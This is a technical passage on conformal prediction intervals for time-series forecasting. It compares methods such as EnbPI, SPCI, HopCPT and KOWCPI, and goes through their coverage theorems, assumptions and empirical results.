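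The printed algorithm takes the (1 − α)-quantile of each list. At α = 0.1, a tenth of outcomes would then fall below the interval and another tenth above it, giving 80% coverage instead of 90%. The reported coverage is close to 90% or higher, so 1 − α is probably a misprint for 1 − α/2.

Jensen and colleagues compared EnCQR with the symmetric version of EnbPI on eleven series. They forecast a day ahead for most of the series and updated the residuals every 24 steps. The table shows coverage for five of the series and, in brackets, the average interval width as a fraction of the data's range. LSTM is a type of recurrent neural network.

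| Series | EnbPI, LSTM | EnCQR, LSTM | EnbPI, random forest | EnCQR, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, Portuguese customer | 88.0% (0.217) | 88.4% (0.210) | 87.6% (0.202) | 90.0% (0.219) |
| Electricity use, Norwegian industry | 92.7% (0.486) | 90.0% (0.296) | 97.9% (0.339) | 96.8% (0.325) |
| Solar power | 91.0% (0.631) | 90.0% (0.354) | 90.6% (0.622) | 91.7% (0.310) |
| Wind power | 90.1% (0.974) | 91.5% (0.859) | 90.0% (0.895) | 90.6% (0.799) |
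| Temperature | 94.0% (0.341) | 94.2% (0.268) | 94.1% (0.305) | 94.3% (0.337) |

On solar power, EnCQR's intervals were 44% to 50% narrower than EnbPI's at about the same coverage. Jensen and colleagues attribute the gain to noise that varies with the hour, and the small differences for the Portuguese customer, whose consumption was the steadiest, support this. Temperature fits this explanation less well, because by their measure it varied most between hours, yet EnCQR's intervals were only 21% narrower with the LSTM and were 10% wider with random forests.

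The conformal correction raised the share of outcomes covered by the LSTM's quantile forecasts from 72% to 90% for solar and from 55% to 90% for the Norwegian industrial customer.

The comparison probably understates what EnbPI can do, because both methods used only three models. With three bootstrap samples, about a quarter of the training points appear in all of them and have no leave-one-out forecast, and most of the others have a forecast from only one model. In EnCQR, by contrast, every point has exactly two models that did not train on it. Jensen and colleagues also tuned the levels of EnCQR's quantile forecasts on validation data. Neither point explains the large difference on solar power, where intervals with one width for the whole day must be too wide at night.

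## What EnbPI guarantees and under which assumptions

Xu and Xie's coverage theorem for EnbPI bounds the difference between 1 − α and the probability that a single interval covers its outcome, given the current inputs. The bound shrinks to zero as the window of residuals grows, provided that the errors in the window have the same distribution and the fitted model approaches the true function.

### The two assumptions

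Each outcome is Y_t = f(X_t) + ε_t, where f is an unknown function and the inputs X_t may include past outcomes. The theorem for a window of T residuals requires two assumptions.

- The T errors in the window and the next error are independent draws from one distribution F, whose density is at most L.
- The model is close to f. The leave-one-out forecasts have a mean squared distance from f of at most δ² over the window, and the new forecast is within δ of f.

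The series itself can be strongly dependent. For example, a random walk satisfies the first assumption if f(X_t) is yesterday's value and the daily steps are independent. But coverage conditional on the current inputs also requires the new error to be independent of those inputs.

### From the residuals to the true errors

EnbPI's interval covers the outcome when the share of past residuals at or below the new residual lies between β and 1 − α + β. If this share equaled F(ε), where ε is the new error, coverage would be exactly 1 − α, because F(ε) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The proof shows in three steps that the share is close to F(ε).

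1. The T true errors have nearly the distribution F. For independent errors, the share below a given value differs from F by more than s, at any value, with probability at most 2·exp(−2Ts²). The proof picks the s that equals this probability, and this s is less than √(log(16T)/T), where log is the natural logarithm.
2. The residuals have nearly the same distribution as the true errors. Since the model's mean squared mistake is at most δ², at most a share δ^(2/3) of its mistakes can exceed δ^(2/3). A smaller mistake moves a residual across a given value only if the true error was already within δ^(2/3) of it, and the limit on the density keeps such errors rare.
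3. The new residual is within δ of the new error, which changes F by at most Lδ.

A hit can turn into a miss, or the reverse, only if F(ε) is very close to one of the two limits. Adding up the steps shows that coverage differs from 1 − α by at most

12√(log(16T)/T) + 4(L + 1)(δ^(2/3) + δ).

Averaging over the inputs gives the same bound for marginal coverage.

### How many residuals the bound needs

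Even with a perfect model, for which δ = 0, the first term is large.

| Residuals T | Length of an hourly series | First term |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 118 points |
| 10,000 | 14 months | 42 points |
| 100,000 | 11 years | 14 points |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 5 points |

The bound contains no information at T = 1,000, because no probability can be off by more than 100 percentage points. Counting the same steps more carefully roughly halves the figures, but still leaves 61 points at T = 1,000. A user who wants to guarantee at least 90% coverage could raise the target by the size of the bound, but only when the bound is below 10 points, which takes about 217,000 residuals.

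Actual coverage is far higher than the proof guarantees. With independent errors and a perfect model, the rank argument gives about 89.8% at T = 1,000. The proof is loose because it requires the whole distribution of residuals to be close to F and does not account for quantiles that are too high offsetting those that are too low.

The model's mistakes add more. For standard Gaussian errors, L is about 0.4, and a δ of 0.01, one hundredth of their standard deviation, adds 32 points. Xu and Xie cite results in which δ shrinks faster than T^(−1/4) for suitable neural networks if f is smooth, and at about T^(−1/2) for the lasso if f is linear with few nonzero coefficients. At a million residuals, the second term would still be 74 points if δ were exactly T^(−1/4), and 6 points if it were exactly T^(−1/2).

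The inequality holds at every T, but forecasters rarely have enough data for it to be informative, and they don't know δ or L. In practice, the guarantee is therefore asymptotic, with coverage approaching 1 − α if δ goes to zero. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes this as giving up distribution-free, finite-sample validity in return for wider use on dependent data.

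A companion theorem shows that EnbPI's interval approaches the shortest interval with exact conditional coverage. This theorem also requires the errors' quantile function to have a bounded slope, which excludes Gaussian errors and all others with an unlimited range.

Xu and Xie point out that their bounds also hold for split conformal prediction, with T as the number of calibration scores. EnbPI gets a residual from every training point, so its bound is smaller. With 1,000 observations, the first term is 118 percentage points for EnbPI and 161 for split conformal prediction that uses half the data for calibration. Both exceed 100, so neither bound restricts coverage.

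### Dependent errors

Only the first step of the proof assumes independent errors, and Xu and Xie replace that step for two kinds of dependence. The table compares how fast the first term shrinks.

| Errors | Rate | Reduction from T = 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | √(log(16T)/T) | 24-fold |
| Linear process (a weighted sum of past independent shocks) | log T/√T | 16-fold |
| Stationary and strongly mixing, coefficients with a finite sum | (log T)^(2/3)/T^(1/3) | 6-fold |

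The rate under mixing is slow because the proof bounds only the mean squared deviation from F, while the inequality for independent errors shows that large deviations are exponentially rare. The constant printed for the mixing case can't be right, because it goes to zero as the dependence weakens, but sampling noise remains even when the errors are independent. Without the proof's final simplification, the term is at least 66 points at a million residuals, however weak the dependence.

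Strong mixing is also hard to check, and Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, note that it can fail even for simple series with short memory. In a standard example, each value is half the previous value plus either 0 or 1/2, depending on a coin toss. The binary digits of today's value then encode every past toss, so the dependence never fades in the way mixing requires. The result for linear processes covers this example. Zhai and colleagues bound the coverage error of split conformal prediction without mixing, and give a test of whether the coverage observed in a series differs from the target by more than chance.

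Dependent errors cause a further problem for coverage given the inputs. If the inputs include past outcomes, they may reveal yesterday's error, which helps to predict today's. Suppose the errors follow an AR(1) process with coefficient 0.6 and EnbPI uses the correct 90% interval for their overall distribution. The next interval then covers the outcome with probability 96% after an error of zero, but 71% after an error of two standard deviations. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) derives a bound of the same form for another score, but states it only for marginal coverage because of this problem. Xu and Xie state theirs for conditional coverage, which is justified only if the new error is independent of the inputs.

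A flexible model might learn to predict part of the error from past outcomes. Its forecasts would then approach f plus the predictable part, and if the remaining errors were independent, the theorem could apply with this sum in place of f. When the residuals stay dependent, the latest ones help predict the next, but quantiles pooled over the whole window don't use this information. In *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series*, Xu and Xie (2023) therefore predict the quantiles from recent residuals and prove an asymptotic guarantee for the resulting intervals.

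### A probability at one step or a frequency over time

ACI's guarantee bounds the share of misses over a run of forecasts, for any data and any model. EnbPI's theorem bounds the probability that a particular interval will miss, but only under its assumptions. Fasel draws the same contrast between EnbPI and conformal PID control.

ACI's bound also tightens as the number of forecasts grows. EnbPI's bound depends on the number of residuals in its window, so more forecasts with the same window do not tighten it.

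On the steadily climbing series, EnbPI's intervals miss every outcome until someone refits the model with a trend, because each new error is larger than every residual in its window. ACI reaches its long-run coverage on this series by issuing infinite intervals.

EnbPI does better than ACI on a stable series. With 1,000 independent residuals and a perfect model, the coverage probability of EnbPI's interval typically differs from 90% by about 1 percentage point. ACI's working level alone fluctuates by about 1.5 points at γ = 0.005, and its threshold also has sampling noise.

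A forecaster can combine ACI and EnbPI by using ACI's update to choose the α for EnbPI's quantiles. ACI's long-run coverage guarantee then holds regardless of how the model behaves, as long as EnbPI issues infinite and empty intervals whenever ACI would. The drawback is extra fluctuation in the level.

### What breaks the guarantee and what sliding repairs

The theorem applies to later intervals only if its assumptions hold again in each new window. Sliding the window can restore the assumption about the errors, but it cannot make an outdated model a better estimate of f.

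Suppose f stays the same but the standard deviation of Gaussian errors doubles. Immediately after the change, a 90% interval computed from a large window covers only 59% of outcomes. Coverage rises to 81% when new residuals make up half the window, and returns to 90% after T outcomes, when the sliding window no longer contains any old residuals.

A shorter window recovers faster but makes the quantiles noisier. For steady drift, Halkiewicz derived a best window length proportional to T^(2/3), where T is the length of the series. This is too long if the distribution drifts less smoothly. If the change over k steps can be as large as a multiple of √(k/T), the best length grows only like T^(1/2). Ignoring constants, the best window for a series of 1,000 observations is then about 32 observations instead of 100. EnbPI's standard window is as long as its training set, which is usually too long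 for a drifting series.

If f itself changes, the effect depends on how it changes. Signed residuals eventually correct a constant shift, as in the website example, so the model only has to be close to f up to a constant. The guarantee returns once the window contains only residuals from after the shift. But if electricity demand starts to rise with temperature, adding a constant can't correct the forecasts. Sliding the window may widen the intervals enough to restore average coverage, but they will still miss too often on hot days. Xu and Xie suspect that a change in f caused EnbPI's poor summer coverage on the Atlanta solar data.

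Errors whose variance depends on the inputs break the conditional guarantee even if nothing changes over time. Suppose the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half. A common width that covers 90% of outcomes overall covers nearly 100% in the low-variance half and 80% in the high-variance half. Sliding the window doesn't help, because it always contains residuals from both halves. Scaling the residuals by an estimate of their spread helps only if that estimate is also accurate.

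The guarantee also fails if the model overfits so badly that its leave-one-out forecasts nearly reproduce the outcomes. The forecasts then differ from f by about the size of the errors, so δ does not shrink, and the residuals are far too small.

### Exchangeable data without an accurate model

The modified EnbPI that coincides with the method of Kim and colleagues is guaranteed marginal coverage of at least 1 − 2α for any model, but only on exchangeable data. To guarantee 90% coverage, the user has to set α = 0.05.

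The factor of two for the jackknife+ itself comes from comparing points in pairs. For each pair, a model is fitted without either point, and the point with the larger error wins. If the interval misses, the new point wins against at least a share 1 − α of the others. At most a share 2α of the points can win that often, because only one point in each pair can win. If the data are exchangeable, the new point is equally likely to be any of the points, so the probability of a miss is at most 2α. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* also constructs a distribution and a fitting procedure for which the coverage is close to 1 − 2α in large samples, so no better guarantee can hold for all models.

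### How neighbouring points leak information

Leave-one-out residuals can be too small in a time series because the omitted point's neighbours stay in the training data. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can greatly reduce the coverage of the ordinary jackknife, even when the dependence is short-lived.

In the main example, each day's value is the sum of that day's random shock and the previous day's shock. Values and shocks are vectors with up to dozens of coordinates, and the prediction set is a ball around the forecast. To forecast the next value, the model finds the two past days most similar to today and averages the values that followed them.

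Suppose the jackknife omits a day in the middle of the series. With many coordinates, the two most similar days are usually the day before and the day after, since each shares a shock with the omitted day. The value that followed the later of these days also contains the new shock in the outcome to be predicted. In a real forecast, the day after has not happened yet, so the second match is an unrelated day. The mean squared error per coordinate is then 2, compared with 1 for the omitted day, so real errors are about 41% larger than those used for calibration. With more coordinates, the size of the error vector varies less in relative terms, so more outcomes fall outside the ball. In the experiments, the jackknife's coverage fell further as the number of coordinates grew, while split conformal prediction stayed close to 90%.

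Jiang and colleagues also constructed an example with a single outcome. The series consists of episodes that last 20 steps on average. The input is constant within an episode, and the outcome fluctuates around the episode's total length. The model estimates this length by counting the training points with the same input. It can count almost the whole episode for a point in the middle of the series, but only the part that has already happened for the new point, so its forecast for the new point is usually too low. The jackknife's intervals covered the outcome far too rarely with most of the five models tested.

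### Leaving out a window

The leave-a-window-out (LWO) method removes the points after the omitted one as well.

1. For each time k, fit the model without point k and the τ points that follow it, and record its error at k.
2. Fit the model to all n points and forecast the new outcome.
3. Use the (1 − α)-quantile of the n errors as the threshold.

The points before k stay in the training data, because a real forecast can use the recent past too. With τ = 0 the method is the ordinary jackknife, and increasing τ does not require more model fits. Jiang and colleagues recommend a τ at least as long as the dependence lasts, but they have no automatic way to choose it that preserves the guarantee.

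The proof places the series on a circle, with τ unobserved points between the new point and the start of the series. Every point, including the new one, is then followed by τ points excluded from its model's training data. If rotating the circle does not change the joint distribution, each error is equally likely to have any rank, as in ordinary conformal prediction. Such a circle exists for moving-average processes if τ is large enough.

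The proof also requires a stable model. Removing a random block of τ + 1 training points may change the error at the new point by more than t only with probability ν or less. If the intervals are widened by t on each side, coverage is at least

1 − α − 2√ν − (τ + 1)/n.

For the model with two nearest neighbours, t is 0 and ν is 2(τ + 1)/n, because the forecast changes only if the block contains one of the neighbours. With τ = 5, the possible loss is 52 points at n = 200 and 7 points at n = 10,000. For stationary β-mixing series in general, the loss is at most 5√(ν + (2τ + 2)/n + 2β(τ)), but this bound requires more widening and a stricter stability condition.

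These bounds are also loose, but unlike EnbPI's theorem they do not require the model to approach f. Barber and Pananjady criticise the theory based on strongly mixing scores because its guarantees hold only if the model is consistent. Their own bound for split conformal prediction needs neither consistency nor stability and is much tighter than the one for LWO, although LWO has the advantage of training on all the data.

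In experiments on the moving-average series with 50 coordinates and 200 training points, LWO's coverage was close to the 90% target for all five models tested, and its prediction sets were much smaller than those of split conformal prediction. The jackknife fell short with ridge regression, nearest neighbours and kernel regression. On solar power data from Alabama, the jackknife's coverage was well below 90% with nearest neighbours, and LWO brought it back close to the target. On San Francisco traffic data, the jackknife usually did well despite the leak.

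Jiang and colleagues did not test EnbPI and leave the extension to bootstrap ensembles open. With ordinary bootstrap samples, computing EnbPI's first residuals using only models that had not trained on any point in the window would require many more models. For a window of six points, only about one sample in 400 omits all six, so an average of nine usable models per point would require about 3,600 models instead of 25. If each sample instead consisted of blocks at least as long as the window, 13% to 37% of samples would omit the whole window, and 25 to 70 models would be enough.

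## Predicting the next error from recent errors

EnbPI and split conformal prediction ignore the order of the residuals in their window, so their intervals are the same whether the largest errors occurred yesterday or months ago. Several other methods use the latest errors to choose the quantiles for each new interval.

### Right on average but wrong today

Suppose the errors of an electricity forecast follow an AR(1) process, in which each error is 0.8 times the previous one plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 6 megawatts. The errors then have an overall standard deviation of 10 megawatts, and the pooled 90% interval extends 16.4 megawatts on each side of the forecast.

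| Latest error (MW) | Coverage of the pooled interval | Correct 90% range for the next error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | −9.9 to 9.9 |
| 10 | 92% | −1.9 to 17.9 |
| 20 | 53% | 6.1 to 25.9 |

The pooled interval covers exactly 90% of outcomes averaged over all days, but it misses almost half the time on the day after an error of 20 megawatts. The ranges in the last column cover 90% of outcomes after every error and are 40% narrower than the pooled interval.

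In this example, the forecaster could add 0.8 times the latest error to the next forecast. This correction doesn't help when only the size of the errors is predictable, as with share returns. Predicting the quantiles of the next error works in both cases.

### Sequential predictive conformal inference

Xu and Xie do this with sequential predictive conformal inference (SPCI), which has five steps.

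1. Compute T out-of-sample residuals. Xu and Xie use EnbPI's leave-one-out ensemble, but any forecasting model will do.
2. Turn the residuals into training examples. The inputs of each example are w consecutive residuals and its outcome is the residual that came next, which gives T − w examples.
3. Fit a quantile random forest to these examples.
4. Use the forest and the latest w residuals to estimate the quantiles of the next residual. As in EnbPI, find the pair at levels β and 1 − α + β that lies closest together, and add both values to the forecast.
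5. After the outcome, add the new residual, drop the oldest and refit the forest.

A decision tree sorts patterns of w residuals into boxes by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether yesterday's residual was above 5 megawatts. An ordinary random forest averages the outcomes in the box that contains the current pattern. A quantile random forest, which Meinshausen introduced in 2006, uses the whole distribution of those outcomes. If the box contains k past patterns, each gets a weight of 1/k in that tree, and the forest averages these weights over its trees. If there are two trees and their boxes contain 5 and 10 patterns, a pattern in both boxes has a weight of 0.15, and a pattern in only the larger box has a weight of 0.05.

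Like NexCP, SPCI takes a weighted quantile of past residuals, but it learns the weights from the data instead of fixing them beforehand. One forest supplies the quantiles for every level, so the search over β needs no further fitting.

### What the coverage theorem assumes

Xu and Xie prove that SPCI's coverage given the current inputs converges to 1 − α as the number of residuals grows. Unlike the theorem for EnbPI, this result does not require the forecasting model to approach the true function. Its conditions concern the residuals and the forest:

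- The distribution of the next residual given the last w is the same at every time.
- The dependence that remains once the last w residuals are known fades with time.
- No past residual has a weight greater than a fixed multiple of 1/T.
- The conditional distribution changes smoothly with the pattern, and its distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing.

Xu and Xie state the condition on dependence in terms of each residual's position in its own conditional distribution, a number between 0 and 1. The covariance between events such as "this position is below 0.3" at two times must depend only on the time between them and shrink to zero as that time grows. A decay as slow as one over the logarithm of the time is enough. If the next residual depends on the past only through the last w residuals, as in the AR(1) example, these positions are independent and the condition holds.

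The condition on the weights conflicts with another step of the proof. If no weight exceeds a fixed multiple of 1/T, the weights are spread over at least a fixed share of the past patterns. But the proof also requires the weights to concentrate on patterns closer and closer to the current one. When residuals vary continuously, the share of past patterns that are this close shrinks to zero. One could remove the conflict by letting the weights shrink more slowly than 1/T and requiring the covariances to have a finite sum.

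The proof also equates coverage given the inputs with coverage given the last w residuals, which is correct only if the inputs contain no further information about the next error. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't bound the coverage error for any finite series. Xu and Xie state a finite-sample guarantee for exchangeable data, but it applies only to a version of SPCI without the forest, which is the same as split conformal prediction.

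### SPCI in simulations

Xu and Xie compared SPCI with EnbPI on a simulated non-stationary series. Its values depended on past values and on a factor that repeated every 12 steps, and its errors followed an AR(1) process with coefficient 0.6. Both methods forecast with random forests, whose inputs included the position in the 12-step cycle. SPCI's intervals covered 94% of outcomes with an average width of 11.23, and EnbPI's covered 91% with an average width of 25.22. Leaving the cycle position out of the inputs made little difference, with average widths of 12.96 for SPCI and 25.41 for EnbPI.

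The correlation in the simulated errors explains little of this gain. A forecaster who knew the true function could give 90% intervals with a width of 4.1 without using the latest error and 3.3 with it. Most of the width in the experiment therefore came from the forecasting model's mistakes, and SPCI must have predicted many of these from the ones just before them.

In a second series, the spread of the errors depended on the inputs, and both methods scaled their residuals by an estimate of that spread. SPCI's intervals were only 7% narrower than EnbPI's and covered 89% of outcomes, compared with 92% for EnbPI.

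Xu and Xie also ran SPCI on the drift and change-point simulations used to test NexCP. The NexCP figures are for the version that weights both the scores and the regression.

| Method | Drift: coverage (width) | Change points: coverage (width) |
|---|---|---|
| NexCP | 91% (3.45) | 91% (4.13) |
| SPCI | 89% (3.33) | 87% (3.85) |
| SPCI, lower α | 90% (3.43) | 90% (4.18) |

Xu and Xie attribute the undercoverage to residuals that were almost independent but whose distribution kept changing. In that case, the latest residuals barely help predict the next one, and the forest is trained on residuals from an outdated distribution. Choosing the narrowest pair of estimated quantiles probably lowers coverage further.

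Lowering α by hand, to 0.09 for drift and 0.075 for change points, restored SPCI's coverage to 90%. With change points, SPCI's intervals were then slightly wider than NexCP's. A forecaster could not have known these values of α in advance, because they depend on coverage in the test period. ACI's update could instead adjust α automatically.

Refitting the forest after every outcome is slow. Auer, Gauch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Time Series with Modern Hopfield Networks*, fitted it only once because refitting took too long on their larger datasets. Even with a single fit, SPCI needed 5 to 10 days for 50 solar radiation series covering three years. On their smallest dataset they could run both versions, and refitting raised coverage by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. Coverage stayed below 86% with both versions, against a target of 90%.

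### HopCPT: learning which past situations are similar

The most relevant errors may be those made under similar conditions, even if they are not recent and the errors before them were different. On a cloudy morning after a week of sunshine, a solar forecaster would do better to use errors from earlier cloudy mornings. Auer and colleagues' method, HopCPT, looks for similar past situations with a modern Hopfield network, a type of associative memory closely related to the attention mechanism in language models.

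HopCPT uses a small neural network to turn the inputs at each time step into a vector. It compares the current vector with every stored one and converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1. It then samples past errors with these weights and uses their α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles to set the ends of the interval. The inputs include the time itself, so the network can also learn to give recent errors more weight.

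During training, the network predicts the absolute error at each step as a weighted average of the absolute errors at all other steps, and adjusts its similarity measure to reduce the squared difference. Auer and colleagues also tried training on the pinball loss, but consistently got worse results. Absolute errors don't distinguish situations with errors near +10 from those with errors near −10. Mixing the two would give an interval from about −10 to +10 when a narrow one on the correct side would do. In the cases Auer and colleagues inspected, however, the network mostly retrieved errors with the right sign.

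In one synthetic series, stretches of small errors alternated with stretches of large ones. Each stretch lasted 1 to 25 steps, and one input revealed the current type. EnbPI lost coverage whenever the errors changed from small to large, while SPCI and NexCP gave wide intervals throughout. HopCPT adjusted its interval width to the type of stretch and kept its coverage. The example favors HopCPT because the other methods don't use that input to set their widths.

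The coverage theory assumes that

- time steps fall into regimes, each with a single error distribution,
- the inputs reveal which regime the next step belongs to,
- errors are approximately independent within a regime.

If HopCPT selected exactly the past steps from the current regime, EnbPI's theory would apply to the errors from those steps alone, and coverage would approach the target as the number of steps grew. HopCPT gives every past step some weight, so the theory describes an idealised version of the method. Auer and colleagues also cite the total variation bound for weighted scores, but that bound does not cover weights learned from the data.

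The table shows their results for forecasts from an LSTM network with a 90% target. They fitted SPCI's forest once and ran EnbPI with only its sliding window, without the leave-one-out ensemble. Each entry gives coverage, with average width in brackets.

| Method | Solar radiation | Air quality | Sap flow in trees | River flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.7% (33.0) | 90.4% (63.0) | 85.8% (817) | 90.9% (2.08) |
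| NexCP | 89.9% (28.2) | 89.8% (62.4) | 90.0% (990) | 90.0% (1.94) |
| EnbPI | 88.2% (24.6) | 87.5% (58.1) | 88.1% (768) | 84.6% (1.55) |
| SPCI | 91.4% (27.8) | 91.0% (62.2) | 90.4% (628) | 92.7% (1.58) |
| HopCPT | 90.1% (17.9) | 89.8% (62.7) | 90.4% (594) | 90.1% (1.39) |

HopCPT's intervals were 36% narrower than SPCI's on solar radiation data, where regimes such as night and day are easy to recognise. HopCPT had no advantage on air quality data.

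A better forecasting model can narrow the intervals more than a better way of choosing residuals. With random forest forecasts of the solar data, split conformal prediction gave intervals with an average width of 174.6, and HopCPT reduced this to 39.0. Split conformal prediction with the LSTM's forecasts gave 33.0.

HopCPT took about 5 hours on the three-year solar data, compared with less than 45 minutes for split conformal prediction, NexCP or ACI. It also needs enough data to learn a useful similarity measure. On the smallest dataset, a nearest-neighbour version with no learning performed best.

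### KOWCPI: kernel weights on patterns of errors

*Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (Lee, Xu and Xie, 2024) keeps SPCI's patterns of w residuals but replaces the forest with a kernel, a formula that turns distance into weight. The method, KOWCPI, gives the most weight to the past patterns closest to the current one and none to patterns beyond a distance that depends on a bandwidth h. Like SPCI, it then picks the pair of weighted quantiles that gives the narrowest interval.

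Plain kernel weights are biased when the similar patterns lie mostly on one side of the current one. Suppose the latest error is 20 megawatts and the closest past errors are 12, 16 and 22. Their average is below 17, so if errors persist, the errors that followed them will tend to be too low to predict the next one. KOWCPI shifts weight towards 22 until the weighted average is 20, while keeping the adjustments to the weights as even as possible. It finds these adjustments by minimising a convex function of one variable at each step, which is fast. The solution printed in the paper balances only the most recent residual in each pattern, although the method's definition requires balance in all w residuals.

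The number of residuals in a pattern limits what the method can learn. For stationary, strongly mixing residuals whose conditional distribution changes smoothly, the coverage error given the current pattern is of order

h² + 1/√(n·h^w),

plus twice the largest single weight. Here n is the number of past patterns. A wide bandwidth includes patterns that differ too much from the current one, while a narrow one leaves too few. With the best bandwidth, these two terms shrink like n^(−2/(w+4)). Halving them takes about 6 times as much data when w is 1, but 128 times as much when w is 10. Lee and colleagues also bound the marginal coverage error, but the bound depends on ideal weights that nobody can calculate, since they involve every possible ordering of the residuals.

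In their experiments, random forests forecast three real series, again with a 90% target.

| Method | Electricity: coverage (width) | Wind speed | Solar radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOWCPI | 90% (0.22) | 91% (2.41) | 90% (48.8) |
| Kernel without adjustment | 89% (0.31) | 95% (3.58) | 41% (20.1) |
| SPCI | 90% (0.29) | 94% (2.61) | 92% (84.2) |
| EnbPI | 93% (0.36) | 92% (5.25) | 87% (106.0) |
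| ACI | 89% (0.32) | 88% (8.26) | 89% (143.9) |

The adjustment made a large difference on the solar data, where the plain kernel covered only 41% of outcomes. KOWCPI had the narrowest intervals of the methods that came close to 90% coverage on all three series. The wind series lasted only a week, so its test period contained about 134 forecasts. On the electricity data, Xu and Xie's own run of SPCI matched KOWCPI's average width of 0.22. That run used a different data split and an ensemble forecast, so part of KOWCPI's lead on this series may come from the set-up.

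KOWCPI needs no neural network, but the user must choose h and w. Lee and colleagues chose h by an information criterion and w on validation data. They acknowledge that coverage sometimes lapses briefly because the method adapts quickly. In the one set of weights they plot, the most recent patterns have the largest weights, so KOWCPI may work partly by favouring recent errors.

### Spectral similarity weights

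Similarity weights are useful only if the chosen features distinguish periods with different errors. In *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) apply a Fourier transform to a window of recent values and record the share of the variation at each of the six lowest frequencies. They give more weight to past scores from windows with similar shares and use ACI's update to adjust the level.

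The coverage shortfall at a single step is at most the sum of two terms, one measuring how much the weighted past scores differ in distribution from the new score and the other measuring sampling noise. The bound assumes that the features come from outside the series and that the residuals are independent given those features. In normal use, the features are calculated from the series itself, so the bound does not apply.

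In simulations with recurring regimes, the weights reduced the average deviation from target coverage within regimes by 17% to 19% compared with equal weights. The reduction was 75% when the features came from an outside variable. But in each of these simulations, either conformal PID control or ACI with scaled errors came closer to target coverage without using spectral information, although its intervals were wider.

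On nine real series, the spectral weights gave no better coverage than ACI. A kernel that simply favoured recent scores did at least as well as the spectral weights. One reason is that the features do not record position within a cycle. A one-year window of monthly data with a regular seasonal pattern has the same frequencies whether it ends in January or July, so the weights cannot match one winter to another.

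Experiments with a related method, which also shortens the calibration window when it detects drift, show how much the choice of feature matters. Opoku and Banahene measured how far coverage at each hour of the day was from 90%. With a regression forecast of electricity use, the average deviation was 5.3 percentage points for both ACI and the spectral method. Weighting past scores by how close they were in clock time reduced it to 1.7 points, not far above the 1.2 points expected from chance. On hourly weather data, the same change reduced the deviation from 6.9 to 1.2 points.

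Opoku and Banahene reported that the drift-aware spectral method produced intervals 28% narrower than ACI's on electricity and 42% narrower on weather, but they later withdrew these results. The spectral method's intervals were centred on the previous hour's value, while ACI's were centred on the value 24 hours earlier, which is usually a worse forecast. When both methods used the same forecast, the differences in width were 0.0% and 0.9%.

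### Recomputing old errors

Weighting doesn't change the past errors, and some of them come from earlier versions of the model. After every outcome, Jun and Ohn's retrospective adjustment replaces the past errors with the latest model's leave-one-out errors.

Suppose electricity demand begins to respond more strongly to temperature. The model makes large errors until it learns the new relation. Once it does, the recomputed errors from the transition also shrink. The method then uses the recomputed errors to build a jackknife+ interval.

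For kernel ridge regression on a window of n points, one fit takes on the order of n³ operations, so refitting without each point in turn would take on the order of n⁴. Jun and Ohn get all the leave-one-out errors and forecasts from a single fit, which they update at each step by removing the effect of the oldest point and adding that of the newest. This reduces the operations per step to the order of n², about 60,000 times fewer for a window of 250 points, ignoring constants.

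Retrospective adjustment has no coverage theorem of its own. Its long-run guarantee comes from ACI's update, which requires the prediction set to be the whole real line when the miscoverage level is below 0 and empty when it is above 1. The paper swaps these two rules. Under the rules as printed, a negative level would give an empty set, the resulting miss would lower the level further, and so every later set would also be empty.

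The recomputed errors can also be too small, because each omitted point's neighbours stay in the training data. ACI's update then has to lower the level to compensate.

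## Forecasts several steps ahead and late outcomes

ACI and quantile tracking adjust each interval using the outcome of the previous forecast. A grid operator who forecasts demand seven days ahead each day can't do this, because six more forecasts go out before the first outcome arrives. A one-day-ahead forecast whose outcome is reported a week late causes the same problem. Forecasting further ahead also makes the errors of successive forecasts overlap, because the periods they span share some of the same days.

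### Why the errors overlap

Suppose each day's value is the previous day's value plus an independent shock. The best forecast for any future day is then today's value, and the error of a seven-day forecast is the sum of the next seven shocks. The errors of Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts share six shocks, so their correlation is 6/7, while errors of forecasts made seven days apart share none. In general, the errors of the best h-step forecasts have a correlation of 1 − k/h at lag k, which reaches zero at lag h.

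Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, extend this result to nonlinear series that depend on their own past. The error of the ideal h-step forecast is a weighted sum of the last h shocks plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for linear series, and for small shocks it shrinks with the square of their size. Errors at different horizons also share shocks. For example, the two-day error includes the shock in the one-day error.

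The latest known h-step error is h steps older than the error the interval must cover. In the random-walk example, these two errors share no shocks, so the known errors don't help predict the next one. The known errors also give less information about the right threshold than the same number of independent errors would, because 700 daily errors of a seven-day forecast span only 100 separate weeks.

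### How delay weakens ACI's correction

The simplest extension of ACI keeps a separate working level for each horizon h and updates it according to whether the newest outcome fell inside the interval issued for it h steps earlier. In *conformalForecast*, an R package for multi-step intervals, Wang and Girolimetto (2026) list this version as having no established long-run guarantee, but a small change to ACI's proof gives one.

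When the level first drops below zero, h − 1 earlier intervals still await their outcomes, and all of them may miss. The outcomes after that belong to infinite intervals, so the level rises again. It therefore never falls below −hγ(1 − α), and by the same reasoning it never exceeds 1 + hγα. Adding up the updates over n outcomes shows that the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + hγ)/(γn).

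At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this version of ACI can have up to about 31 excess misses with twelve-step forecasts, compared with 21 for one-step forecasts. The same bound holds if outcomes arrive in batches of h and the level stays fixed within each batch. Hallberg Szabadváry (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online*, states the original bound for every horizon. That bound lacks the extra factor h, but the difference is small at short horizons.

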